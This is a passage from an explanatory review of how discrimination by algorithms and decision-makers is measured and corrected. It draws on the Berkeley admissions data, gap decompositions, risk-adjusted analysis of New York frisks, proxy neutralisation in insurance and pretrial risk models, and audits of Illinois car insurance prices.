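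**Varying what the decision-maker perceives.** Many researchers avoid the problem by studying perceived race. An experimenter can change the name on a job application or hide a person's appearance without having to imagine the person as a member of another race, as Nilforoshan and colleagues note. Auditors can make the same changes to résumés that a model reads. This approach doesn't help with the lender's blind model, which receives no name or other sign of the group for an auditor to change. The auditor can only change the district, which measures only the district's effect.

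Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving someone's race involves more than registering a label. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who waves a stick and mutters, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. Viewers who see the hat see a witch casting a spell instead of a woman talking to herself, so they perceive a different act as well as a different kind of person.

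Likewise, studies have found that distinctively Black names lead people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. A researcher who holds class and criminal record constant must either deny that these assumptions are part of perceiving race, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible, or admit to removing part of the effect of race. A moral view about which people deserve equal treatment can justify removing it, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend that view. They do not think empirical tests of discrimination are impossible.

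In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, the economist Evan Rose (2022) accepts that race is a social category and models how discrimination might still be measured without treating race as a separate cause. A decision-maker sees characteristics X, such as skin colour, clothing, speech and criminal history. A "race function" r(X) converts these into a perceived race from 0 (most white) to 1 (most Black). The decision can depend on r(X), on X itself, or on both, and Rose counts only the dependence on r(X) as discrimination.

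The difficulty is that r(X) cannot change while X stays the same. Rose cites an experiment in which people were more likely to classify a face as white when it appeared above a suit and tie than above a janitor's overalls. Similarly, about 80% of both girls named Bria and girls named Tamika are recorded as Black at birth, but fewer than 30% of survey respondents associated the name Bria with being Black, compared with nearly 90% for Tamika.

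Statistical controls can hide discrimination. If a researcher compares Black and white workers with similar schooling and test scores, employers may also perceive less racial difference between them. Rose found this in US survey data that included recordings of people's speech. Controls for education, region and test scores reduced the wage gap, but they also reduced the differences in skin shade and in how often listeners identified a speaker as Black. If speech determines perceived race, the controls explain 40% less of the wage gap than they seem to.

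Rose suggests either looking for characteristics, such as skin colour, that change perceived race but that a decision-maker has no legitimate reason to care about, or comparing people who ought to be equally valuable to the decision-maker. Both methods need a judgement about what ought to matter, which concedes much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue. But once researchers make that judgement explicit, they still have something they can measure.

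### Values in the drawing of the graph

Hu (2026), in *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, an early workshop draft, argues that we can't divide the work so that statisticians establish what race causes and the public then decides which effects are wrong. One common definition of the direct effect of race on hiring is the effect that remains when everything else is held fixed. But a more detailed description of how race affects hiring can always add an intermediate step. Even an openly racist employer acts through hostility or distrust, and if those count as mediators, no direct effect remains, which would imply that the employer hasn't discriminated.

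To decide which factors to hold fixed, an analyst needs an account of how race affects hiring. Hu considers a company that recruits through its employees' friends in a society with segregated social networks. An analyst who treats referrals as one of the ways race affects hiring will let them vary with race, while one who treats them as a separate factor that happens to correlate with race will hold them fixed and may find no effect. Hu argues that data alone cannot settle this choice, which depends partly on views about responsibility for racial inequality. If so, an expert's moral views can shape the result before any public debate.

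This goes further than the point that a graph does not determine which routes are allowed, because it also applies to drawing the graph. It matters less for whether a program directly uses the group, since a program has a definite list of inputs and the blind model's list does not include the group. But it does apply to the graph of default: if the lender began to record savings, some of the 0.10 that the table lists as a direct effect would become an indirect effect through savings, and someone would have to decide whether the lender may use that route.

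## How much of a gap is excused when other features explain it?

Many auditors compare members of different groups who are alike in some respect, such as the department they applied to, without making causal claims. They call a gap "explained" if it disappears in that comparison. An explained gap can still be unfair, depending on which features they used for the comparison.

### Admissions at Berkeley

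Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, studied 12,763 applications to Berkeley for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, which meant 277 fewer women than at equal rates. But of the 85 departments the researchers could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, while six admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64.

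Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
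| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Bickel and colleagues calculated that 1,433 women would have got in across the whole university if each department had admitted both sexes at the same rate. The actual number was 1,493. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) points out that no one sued the university over these figures, although retellings often say someone did.

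The comparison within departments is good evidence that admissions committees did not, on the whole, favour men. It assumes that the men and women applying to a department were equally well qualified, which Bickel and colleagues took as given because they could not easily test it. If the women were better qualified, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination. A total for the whole university can also hide departments that favour men if others favour women by as much.

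The comparison also doesn't show that women had a fair chance of reaching the less crowded departments. Departments that required less mathematics tended to be harder to get into, and Bickel and colleagues thought that schooling and socialisation had steered women away from mathematics. They concluded that the bias came from earlier stages of education.

Comparing within departments also leaves the number of places in each department unquestioned. Bickel and colleagues imagined a university with two departments, machismatics and social warfare, each with 600 applicants. Machismatics admits half of each sex and social warfare admits a third. Most men apply to the first and most women to the second, so the university admits 45% of men and 38% of women, although neither department treats the sexes differently. If the university moved 50 places from machismatics to social warfare, both departments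 would admit the same share of applicants and the overall gap would close. An auditor who only looks within departments would have no reason to consider moving places.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Social scientists have a standard way to calculate how much of a gap a feature explains. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a version for rates in 1955. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973, unaware of her work or each other's. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method.

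An analyst first fits a separate line to each group, with intercept a and slope b. If ȳ is a group's average outcome and x̄ its average value of the feature, then

ȳ_B − ȳ_A = b_A(x̄_B − x̄_A) + [(a_B − a_A) + (b_B − b_A)x̄_B]

The first term, the *explained* part, is the gap that would remain if the feature had the same relation to the outcome in group B as in group A. The bracket is the *unexplained* part, which arises because people with the same characteristics have different outcomes in the two groups.

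In the lending example, the district explains 0.030 of the 0.13 gap in actual default and all of the 0.066 gap in the blind model's scores. These figures match the indirect effects in the previous section because that section assumed no confounding.

The formula uses group A's slope to value the difference in characteristics, but an analyst could equally well use group B's, or an average of the two. This changes the result for the six Berkeley departments, where the gap is 14 points before rounding. At the men's admission rates, the choice of department explains all 14 points. At the women's rates, it explains 21, which leaves an unexplained gap of 7 points in women's favour. Kitagawa's method averages the two sets of rates and leaves 3.5 points in women's favour. The results differ mainly because of department A, where women did much better than men but few women applied. Freedman and colleagues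 instead weight each department by its total number of applicants, which gives adjusted admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

Oaxaca treated the unexplained part of the wage gap between men and women as an estimate of discrimination. That part can also contain the effects of anything the analyst didn't measure. For example, Black men in the southern United States long had worse schools than white men, so each year of education raised their wages by less. The decomposition counts this difference as unexplained even if employers paid equally for schooling of equal quality. The difference might still result from discrimination, but by school authorities rather than employers. The explained part can contain discrimination too, if the difference in characteristics results from unfair treatment elsewhere.

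### From explained to excused

Computer scientists later used this kind of calculation to decide how much of a disparity a model should be allowed to keep. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), argued that methods for removing discrimination should leave the part that a feature such as education can explain. The same three researchers developed this further in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013). Their formula for the explained part of a gap between men and women is

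Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × ½[P(+ | e, men) + P(+ | e, women)]

where e stands for each value of the explanatory feature and + for a favourable decision. This is the same as Kitagawa's formula. The rest of the gap is what they call illegal discrimination, although no court uses this calculation as a definition.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) reports the argument that removing the whole gap can amount to reverse discrimination. For example, if Bickel and colleagues' invented university has a fixed number of places in each department, it can equalise men's and women's overall admission rates only if at least one department admits women at a higher rate than men.

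Someone has to choose the explanatory features before calculating how much of a gap they explain. In an example from *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), working hours can explain part of a salary gap between men and women, but being a husband or a wife can't, because salaries should not depend on it. Both features correlate with gender, so correlation alone doesn't show which one an employer may use.

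*Conditional demographic parity* turns this idea into a requirement for models. If ŷ is the prediction, s the group and l the features that the auditor accepts as legitimate, it requires

E[ŷ | l, s] = E[ŷ | l]

so that people with the same legitimate features get the same average prediction in every group. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, point out that many fairness criteria have this form. For yes-or-no decisions, conditioning on nothing gives ordinary demographic parity, and conditioning on the actual outcome gives equal error rates.

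The strongest legal case for a conditional measure comes from Europe. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, as standard statistical evidence for discrimination cases, so that courts would have consistent figures while judges remained free to decide which disparities were justified. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, they add that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination. They therefore object to "bias preserving" metrics, which accept existing inequality as a baseline. Equal error rates are an example, because a model that perfectly copied prejudiced decisions would make no errors for any group when judged against those decisions. The same model would fail conditional demographic parity if the decision-makers had treated equally qualified men and women differently.

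A conditional measure can preserve bias if the auditor conditions on the wrong feature. When the pandemic prevented exams in England in 2020, an algorithm assigned grades based partly on each school's past results. It marked down strong pupils at schools with weak records. According to Wachter and colleagues, this disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. An auditor who treated a school's past results as a legitimate feature would have excused this part of the gap.

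### Why a blind model can always pass

The blind lending model satisfies conditional demographic parity if the auditor conditions on district, because everyone in the same district gets the same score. District then fully explains the gap between the groups. It would still do so if the model gave district ten times as much weight, or if district were unrelated to default.

The same is true of any blind model that always gives the same output for the same inputs. If an auditor conditions on all of those inputs, the audit compares only people with identical scores. A lender could therefore use an almost perfect proxy for race and still pass. The result depends on which features the auditor may condition on, much as a path-specific analysis depends on which paths the analyst allows.

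*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) raises a different objection to conditional demographic parity. If groups differ in their true risk even when their legitimate features match, conditional demographic parity forces a model to ignore the difference. UK law sometimes allows decision-makers to use such differences, as when lenders and insurers use age to price risk. The paper therefore proposes "conditional estimation parity", which requires the average *error* to be the same in each group among people with the same legitimate features.

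The blind lending model fails this test because, within each district, its error is 0.10 higher for members of A than for members of B. A fully informed model that used the group would have no error, so it would pass. But it would fail conditional demographic parity, because its scores would differ by 0.10 between neighbours from different groups. If the groups were races, using such a model would normally be direct discrimination. The test is also hard to apply because nobody observes an applicant's true risk.

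### Too few controls and too many

An auditor who leaves out a relevant feature may find discrimination where there is none. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of loan officers who consider payment history, which the auditor's data don't record. If payment history correlates with race, applicants of different races who look alike in the data may get different decisions for a legitimate reason.

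Adding features can cause the opposite mistake, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls *included-variable bias*. He illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. If an analyst compared Black and white workers only within groups with the same diploma status, the racial gap would shrink, but only because the analyst had controlled for the disputed requirement. Jung and colleagues note that an analyst who studied redlining and controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

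Auditors can't rely on controlling for every available feature. In Hu's example of a company that recruits through its employees' friends, controlling for referrals may remove the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

As a compromise, Ayres suggests including a possible proxy but capping its coefficient at a level the decision-maker can justify. In the lending example, a cap of 0.05, the district's own relation to default, would excuse 0.030 of the gap in scores and leave 0.036 unexcused. This seems more sensible than excusing all of the gap or none of it. But Jung and colleagues point out that such caps are difficult to choose and defend in practice.

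Another approach, the *outcome test* proposed by the economist Gary Becker, avoids controls by looking at the results of decisions. An auditor compares repayment rates among people who received loans. If borrowers from one group repay more often, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. But the test can mislead when the groups contain different mixtures of risk. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If the white applicants who qualify all have a 95% chance and the Black applicants who qualify all have a 99% chance, the test will wrongly indicate that the bank held Black applicants to a higher standard.

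In the lending example, a lender that refuses everyone with a score above 0.12 accepts only people who live outside D. Among those accepted, members of B default at a rate of 0.15 and members of A at 0.05. By the outcome test, the lender would therefore seem too lenient towards B, although it refuses 80% of that group.

### Controlling for risk alone

Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression*, which uses features only as far as they help predict the outcome that matters. The auditor first estimates each person's risk from all the available information, including race or sex. The next step is to fit

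log odds of the decision = θ_group + g(risk)

where g is a flexible curve and θ_group measures how differently the decision-maker treats a group from others at the same risk. The auditor then checks how much the result could change if decision-makers had seen something that the data leave out.

They applied this to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. The police frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

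| What the comparison holds fixed | Odds of a frisk compared with white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
| Nearly everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 times (Black), 1.6 times (Hispanic) |

Controlling for nearly everything concealed much of the disparity in frisks because officers relied on signs such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon. The risk-adjusted disparity was larger than the raw one because an estimated 2.7% of the white people stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people. The disparities remained even when Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of being frisked and the odds of carrying a weapon.

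They also simulated officers who followed a rule that did not use race. Controlling for all the rule's inputs showed almost no disparity, just as controlling for district does for the blind lending model. But among people of equal risk, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these figures almost exactly.

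The method works less well for the lending example. If the auditor includes group in the risk estimate, no member of A has the same risk as any member of B, so the auditor can't compare applicants with equal risk. The closest pair is a member of A in D, with a risk of 0.10, and a member of B outside D, with a risk of 0.15. The lender refuses the first and accepts the second, which suggests bias against A. If the auditor leaves group out, the estimated risk is the blind model's own score, so the model passes automatically. Neither version detects the 0.036 that comes from using the district as a stand-in for the group. Including group also means accepting its effect on default as a legitimate reason for different treatment, even if that effect results from past exclusion.

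A single average can also hide how the gap between two groups varies with risk. In New York, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than equally risky Black people when both were low-risk, but less often when both were high-risk. Jung and colleagues don't think the law has settled which group suffers a disparate impact in such cases.

Risk adjustment is only as accurate as the record of outcomes. Jung and colleagues chose to study frisks partly because officers either find a weapon or they don't. Suppose a lender's staff overlook late payments by members of A but record them as defaults for members of B. The risk estimates for B will then be too high. If the lender refuses more members of B because of those estimates, it will appear to treat people of equal risk equally.

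The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar fault. It automatically selected patients for extra care by predicted cost, so Black and White patients with the same predicted cost were equally likely to be selected. An auditor who adjusted for cost instead of illness would have found no disparity.

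## What happens when a proxy is removed, adjusted or neutralised?

A lender whose model uses the district as a stand-in for the group could delete the district or keep it with less weight. *Neutralising* a feature means keeping only the weight that reflects its own relation to the target, which for the district is 0.05 out of 0.11. The table compares both remedies with the blind model and a model that uses the group openly. The average score is 0.125 in every case, and the error is the average squared difference between an applicant's score and true risk.

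| Model | Score outside D | Score in D | Gap between groups | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group | 0.05 (A), 0.15 (B) | 0.10 (A), 0.20 (B) | 0.130 | 0 |
| Blind | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.0016 |
| Neutralised | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.0025 |
| District deleted | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0046 |

Deleting the district closes the gap only because everyone then gets the same score. Neutralising it removes the 0.036 of the gap that came from guessing the group and keeps the 0.030 that came from the district's own relation to default. The neutralised model is somewhat less accurate than the blind model, because guessing the group helps to predict default in this town.

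Not every member of group B gains from neutralising. It lowers the scores of everyone in D, including members of A, and raises the scores of everyone outside D. The score of a B member outside D rises from 0.07 to 0.10, still below their true risk of 0.15.

Neutralising the proxy may not change any decisions. If the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0.12, the blind and neutralised models both accept 80% of A and 20% of B. With a single feature, neutralising moves the scores closer together but leaves applicants in the same order. With several features, the order can change because the district counts for less relative to income or debt.

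### Averaging over the groups

Pope and Sydnor proposed a method of this kind in 2011 to eliminate proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than a ban on contentious variables. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues gave insurers a general formula. To apply it, a lender first fits a model that includes group membership. The lender then calculates what the model would predict for an applicant as a member of each group, and averages those predictions, weighting them by each group's share of the whole population.

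Let μ(x, s) be the first model's prediction for features x and group s. Then

blind score = Σ μ(x, s) P(s | x)

neutralised score = Σ μ(x, s) P(s)

where each sum covers all the groups. The blind score weights the groups by their shares among people with the same features, which is how it guesses an applicant's group. For someone outside D it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. The neutralised score gives every applicant the same weights, so outside D it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two formulas agree if the group has no relation to the outcome among people with the same features.

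The first model can be of any type, and the lender doesn't have to measure the proxy effect before removing it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, add that causal reasoning can justify the change of weights if the right causal relationships hold. In the lending example, the neutralised score of 0.15 equals the default rate if the whole town were moved into D. But the score still reflects any unrecorded confounder, such as wealth.

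Weighting by population shares can also give the wrong average. Suppose the default rate were 0.20 for members of B in D and 0.05 for everyone else. The true average would be 0.11, but neutralised scores of 0.05 outside D and 0.125 inside it would average only about 0.088. A lender that set interest rates by these scores would lose money. Lindholm and colleagues allow other weights for this reason. Giving B a weight of 80% would raise the score in D to 0.17 and the average to 0.11.

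A newer method changes the probabilities behind a price until the price is no longer sensitive to the attribute. In an example in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), where men cost the insurer more than women on average, the resulting premium for the riskiest customers was higher than even the best estimate for men. This can't happen with a neutralised price, which is an average of the groups' predictions and so always lies between the lowest and the highest.

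### New York's pretrial data

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) tested these ideas on decisions to release or detain people awaiting trial. They predicted who would fail to appear in court, using 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which courts released Black or white men before trial. Their inputs resembled those of a widely used risk score: age, type of charge, past convictions, past failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest.

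Every one of these inputs correlated with race, so excluding all correlated inputs would have left nothing to predict with. Yang and Dobbie therefore compared four models. The first used race, and the second left it out. The third neutralised the inputs by fitting a model with race and then giving every defendant the same average value for it. The fourth was fitted to white defendants alone and then applied to everyone. The table shows the results if a court released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

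| Model | Black share of those released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Drops race | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Neutralised | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted to white defendants | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city over the period, about 3,500 more Black defendants would have been released under the neutralised model than under the model that dropped race, with 76 more failures to appear. Both models have the same release rate, so about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released.

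Most of the change came from dropping race, and neutralising added only 0.9 percentage points. The inputs were weak proxies for race in this model. For example, being ten years older lowered the predicted chance of failing to appear by 2.6 points when the model included race and by 2.8 when it did not. The benefit of neutralising shrank as the release rate rose. When the court released 70% of defendants, it released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants using the model fitted to white defendants than using the model that dropped race.

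Accuracy fell very little, but it was low to begin with, since even the model that used race explained less than 5% of the variation in who failed to appear. A model that predicts better, or relies more on a proxy, could lose more accuracy. The data also cover only people whom judges released, so the inputs may relate differently to risk among those they detained.

In the lending example, a model fitted only to group A would score everyone outside D at 0.05 and everyone inside it at 0.10. The gap would again be 0.030, but the average score would be 0.075 when the true default rate is 0.125, so the lender could use the scores to rank applicants but not to set interest rates. Fitting a model to one group also treats that group's pattern as the standard for everyone, although patterns can differ between groups. In the New York data, a property charge predicted fewer failures to appear across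 all defendants but more among white defendants.

### Altering the feature itself

A lender can also change the recorded values of a feature before the model uses them. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma gives the example of credit history, which helps predict default but can reveal an applicant's age. Capping its length would hide who the oldest applicants are while keeping some of its value for predicting default.

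Sharma's "feature adjuster" automates this for features that fail his detection test. It uses each person's other features to calculate a correction, which it adds to their value for the failing feature. The adjuster is trained to reduce the group's share of the people in the feature's most revealing region while keeping the corrections small. It requires data on people's groups only during training.

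The adjuster was tested on 2018 census survey data from California, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Having little education was a sign of belonging to the census category "some other race alone", which covers about 12% of people in the data but 29% of those in the range of education levels that most reveals membership. Deleting education lowered the model's area under the curve from 0.896 to 0.887. A moderate correction reduced the group's share of that range to 16% and kept 77% of the performance that deletion would have lost. A stronger correction reduced the share to 14% and kept 51%. Random noise did much worse, removing about nine tenths of the performance benefit of education while lowering the share only to 26%.

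These results are less reassuring than they look, because the correction depends only on features that the model also receives. A sufficiently flexible model could calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The inputs together therefore reveal as much as before, even though the adjusted feature reveals less by itself. The method also can't help in the lending example, where the model has no other features from which to calculate a correction. Sharma does not claim that an adjusted feature complies with all anti-discrimination law.

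### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Another remedy is to keep the features and look for a different model. Suppose ten people apply for loans, five from group A and five from group B, and three in each group would repay. One model accepts all three applicants who would repay from A but only one from B. Another accepts two from each group. Neither accepts anyone who would not repay, and each wrongly refuses two people who would, so both are right about eight people out of ten. But only the first treats the groups unequally. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) calls the existence of many equally accurate models "model multiplicity", and describes how a developer could train a large set of them and choose the one with the least disparity.

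*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than its first one and about as accurate. This conclusion is based on the number of possible models, not on how often companies that searched have succeeded. It applies only to models that are less accurate than their data allow. The blind lending model is already the best predictor that uses the district alone, so any alternative with the same input has a larger error. Models with hundreds of features probably have much more room for improvement.

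Critics worry that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that a firm should keep training models as long as it can expect a large enough reduction in disparity, and offers a statistical procedure for showing that it has searched enough. Such a procedure is useful because a firm that tries a thousand models on the same test data may pick one whose small disparity is partly due to luck.

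Finding an alternative is harder for outsiders. The straightforward ways require the firm's trained model or much of its training data, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out, and a rejected applicant usually has neither.

A model with a smaller gap may still use proxies. Yeom and colleagues describe a "repair" to a racially biased policing model that lowers the scores of arbitrarily chosen members of the disadvantaged race until the group averages are equal. The blind lender could do this by giving a score of 0.07 to 60 of every 80 members of B who live in D. Both groups would then average 0.092, but the other 20 would keep their original scores of 0.18. A search can also overcorrect by penalising the part of the gap that reflects the district's own relation to default.

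### Objections to neutralising

**Neutralising needs data that lenders may not have.** To fit the first model, the lender needs to know the groups of past borrowers, though not those of new applicants. US law restricts the collection of data on race, so lenders often have to estimate it, and mistakes in the estimates can undo most of the benefit. If the labels are wrong for a random 20% of each group in the lending example, the first model attributes too little of the risk to the group and too much to the district. Neutralising then gives scores of 0.078 and 0.172, and a gap of 0.056 instead of 0.030.

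A lender that knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for the errors. It can therefore use deliberately obscured records, such as answers changed at random to protect individuals. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* studies pricing with this kind of data.

Lindholm and colleagues propose a multi-task network that needs the protected attribute for only some customers. It uses the ordinary features to produce a separate price for each group, and the insurer then averages the prices. Another part of the network predicts the group of customers who haven't disclosed it, so that their records can still be used in training. On artificial data, the network was about as accurate as a standard one when every customer's group was known. When many customers' groups were missing, it was much more accurate than a standard network trained only on the complete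 records. However, the insurer has to build a tool that guesses people's protected characteristics, which some customers and regulators may dislike even though the tool is meant to stop prices from depending on those characteristics.

**Neutralising a proxy can leave a gap between groups.** The neutralised lending model still scores members of B 0.030 higher on average. Lindholm and colleagues define indirect discrimination as only the effect of inferring the protected attribute, and set disparate impact aside. Their paper *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example in which the attribute adds nothing to the prediction, so the price does not discriminate even indirectly by their definition. The price still fails the three most popular criteria for fairness between groups, a result they call puzzling. Yang and Dobbie likewise do not aim to release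 equal shares of Black and white defendants.

Critics can reply that past exclusion may have caused the district's own relation to default. If lenders avoided D because members of B lived there, its residents may now default more often whichever group they belong to. Neutralising treats this higher risk as a fact about the district, but no choice of weights can settle whether the lender should be allowed to use it.

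*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* objects that methods meant to purge race from a model's inputs assume that race and its proxies are separable. These methods start with a recorded race for each person, supplied by that person or an institution. But people and institutions have long decided who belongs to which race by looking at the features that developers now call proxies. In the late nineteenth century, US census takers had instructions to classify people of mixed Native American and white descent partly by the community they lived in. Nineteenth-century courts used hair texture and nose shape. If where people live has helped to determine their race, the article argues, it makes little sense to ask what the neighbourhood predicts apart from race. It presents this as a conceptual problem rather than a fault in the statistics.

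The calculation can still work despite this objection. It needs only recorded groups and enough people who live where their group usually doesn't, such as the members of A who live in D. If everyone in B lived in D and nobody else did, the data could not show how much of the extra default was associated with the district and how much with the group. Neutralising would then depend on guesses about people who don't exist. Highly segregated cities can present a similar problem.

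The objection is stronger against the claim that the resulting scores are "race-neutral". A neutralised model no longer uses the district to guess which race an applicant would report, but it can still act on conditions that are part of what it means to belong to that group in that town. Yang and Dobbie use "race-neutral" only to mean that the model doesn't make that guess, so a regulator who took it to mean that the scores are also free of those conditions would be misreading their result. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* adds that checking outcomes instead does not avoid the problem, because someone must still decide how large a racial difference is legitimate.

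**Prices can undo the correction.** An insurer or lender rarely charges exactly what it expects a customer to cost. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) reports findings that a fair cost model does not necessarily lead to fair prices, because customers respond to prices and companies adjust prices to demand. Suppose residents of D have few other banks to choose from and the lender adds a margin of 0.06 to their price. The difference between the districts rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and the gap between the groups returns to 0.066, the same as under the blind model. Huang and Hooker propose auditing the prices that customers face.

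A lender that neutralises voluntarily could also lose customers to competitors. It would price loans outside D for a default rate of 0.10 when the actual rate there is 0.07, so a rival with a blind model could undercut it. It would keep its customers in D, where it had priced loans for a default rate of 0.15 but the actual rate is 0.18. A rule that applied to all lenders would prevent this.

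## What have audits of pricing, lending and public benefits found?

In the lending example, we know everyone's group and true risk, as well as the model. Auditors of real systems usually lack at least one of these, and they can often show that prices or scores differ between groups but not that a proxy causes the difference.

### Car insurance in Illinois

US car insurers often charge more in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to minorities, and the industry says this reflects a higher risk of accidents. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tested that explanation. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how the journalists took quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a clean record who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry, and compared them with the average amount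 insurers had paid out per insured car in each zip code. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more in mostly minority zip codes than in white ones of similar risk.

In May 2026 Huang and Hooker reanalysed the Illinois quotes. In 104 of the 923 zip codes, at least half the population was non-white. The average premium there was $482 a year, about 35% more than the $356 charged elsewhere, although average payouts were only 12% higher. They then controlled for average payouts and for Chicago, where state law makes each company charge one price for part of the cover. All 34 insurers still charged more in minority zip codes, by between $34 and $158 a year.

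No insurer passed the audit, which required each one to provide positive evidence that its gap was small. The stricter of the audit's two limits, taken from draft insurance rules in Colorado, was 5% of the average premium, or $18.51.

### The coefficient-shift test

A price gap doesn't show which variable, if any, acts as a proxy. To find out, Huang and Hooker used a coefficient-shift test. The auditor fits one regression without the sensitive attribute and another with it, then measures how far the coefficient on the suspected proxy moves. In a regression of actual defaults in the lending example, adding group membership lowers the district's coefficient by 55%, from 0.11 to 0.05.

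The auditor then divides the shift by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample. According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats the two coefficients as independent and adds their variances. But both regressions use the same quotes, so the coefficients tend to rise and fall together, and most of the variation cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The correct formula is

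Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2Cov(φ, φ′)

where φ and φ′ are the coefficients without and with the attribute. Omitting the last term made the standard errors about twelve times too large. At Metropolitan Property & Casualty, for example, the coefficient shifted by 12.5%. That was 1.34 standard errors by the usual formula, short of the 1.645 needed for significance, but 15.73 by the corrected one. The usual formula gave no significant shifts at any insurer, while the corrected one gave significant shifts at all 34. At 16 of them the shift was also above 10%, which Huang and Hooker had chosen as the smallest shift that matters in practice.

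The correction matters, but the result is weaker evidence of proxy use than it seems. The suspected proxy, the average payout in each zip code, was also the legitimate measure of risk in the first test, because the public data contain no other rating variable. The regressions also explain prices rather than claims, and such a test can miss proxy use. In the lending example, a regression of the blind model's *scores* on district gives district a weight of 0.11 with or without the group, because district fully determines the score. The test would find no shift, even though more than half of that weight comes from district standing in for the group.

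When prices produce a shift, the omitted-variable formula gives its size as the gap in log prices times the slope from regressing minority status on payouts, controlling for Chicago. That slope depends only on the zip codes, so it is the same for every insurer, and the published figures imply that it is about 0.09. The 34 significant shifts therefore largely repeat the finding of 34 price gaps.

The 10% threshold can flag an insurer with a smaller price gap than one it leaves unflagged. It flags USAA Casualty, with a gap of $35 a year, but not State Farm, with a gap of $92, because the percentage is largest for companies whose prices barely follow local payouts.

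### The industry's reply

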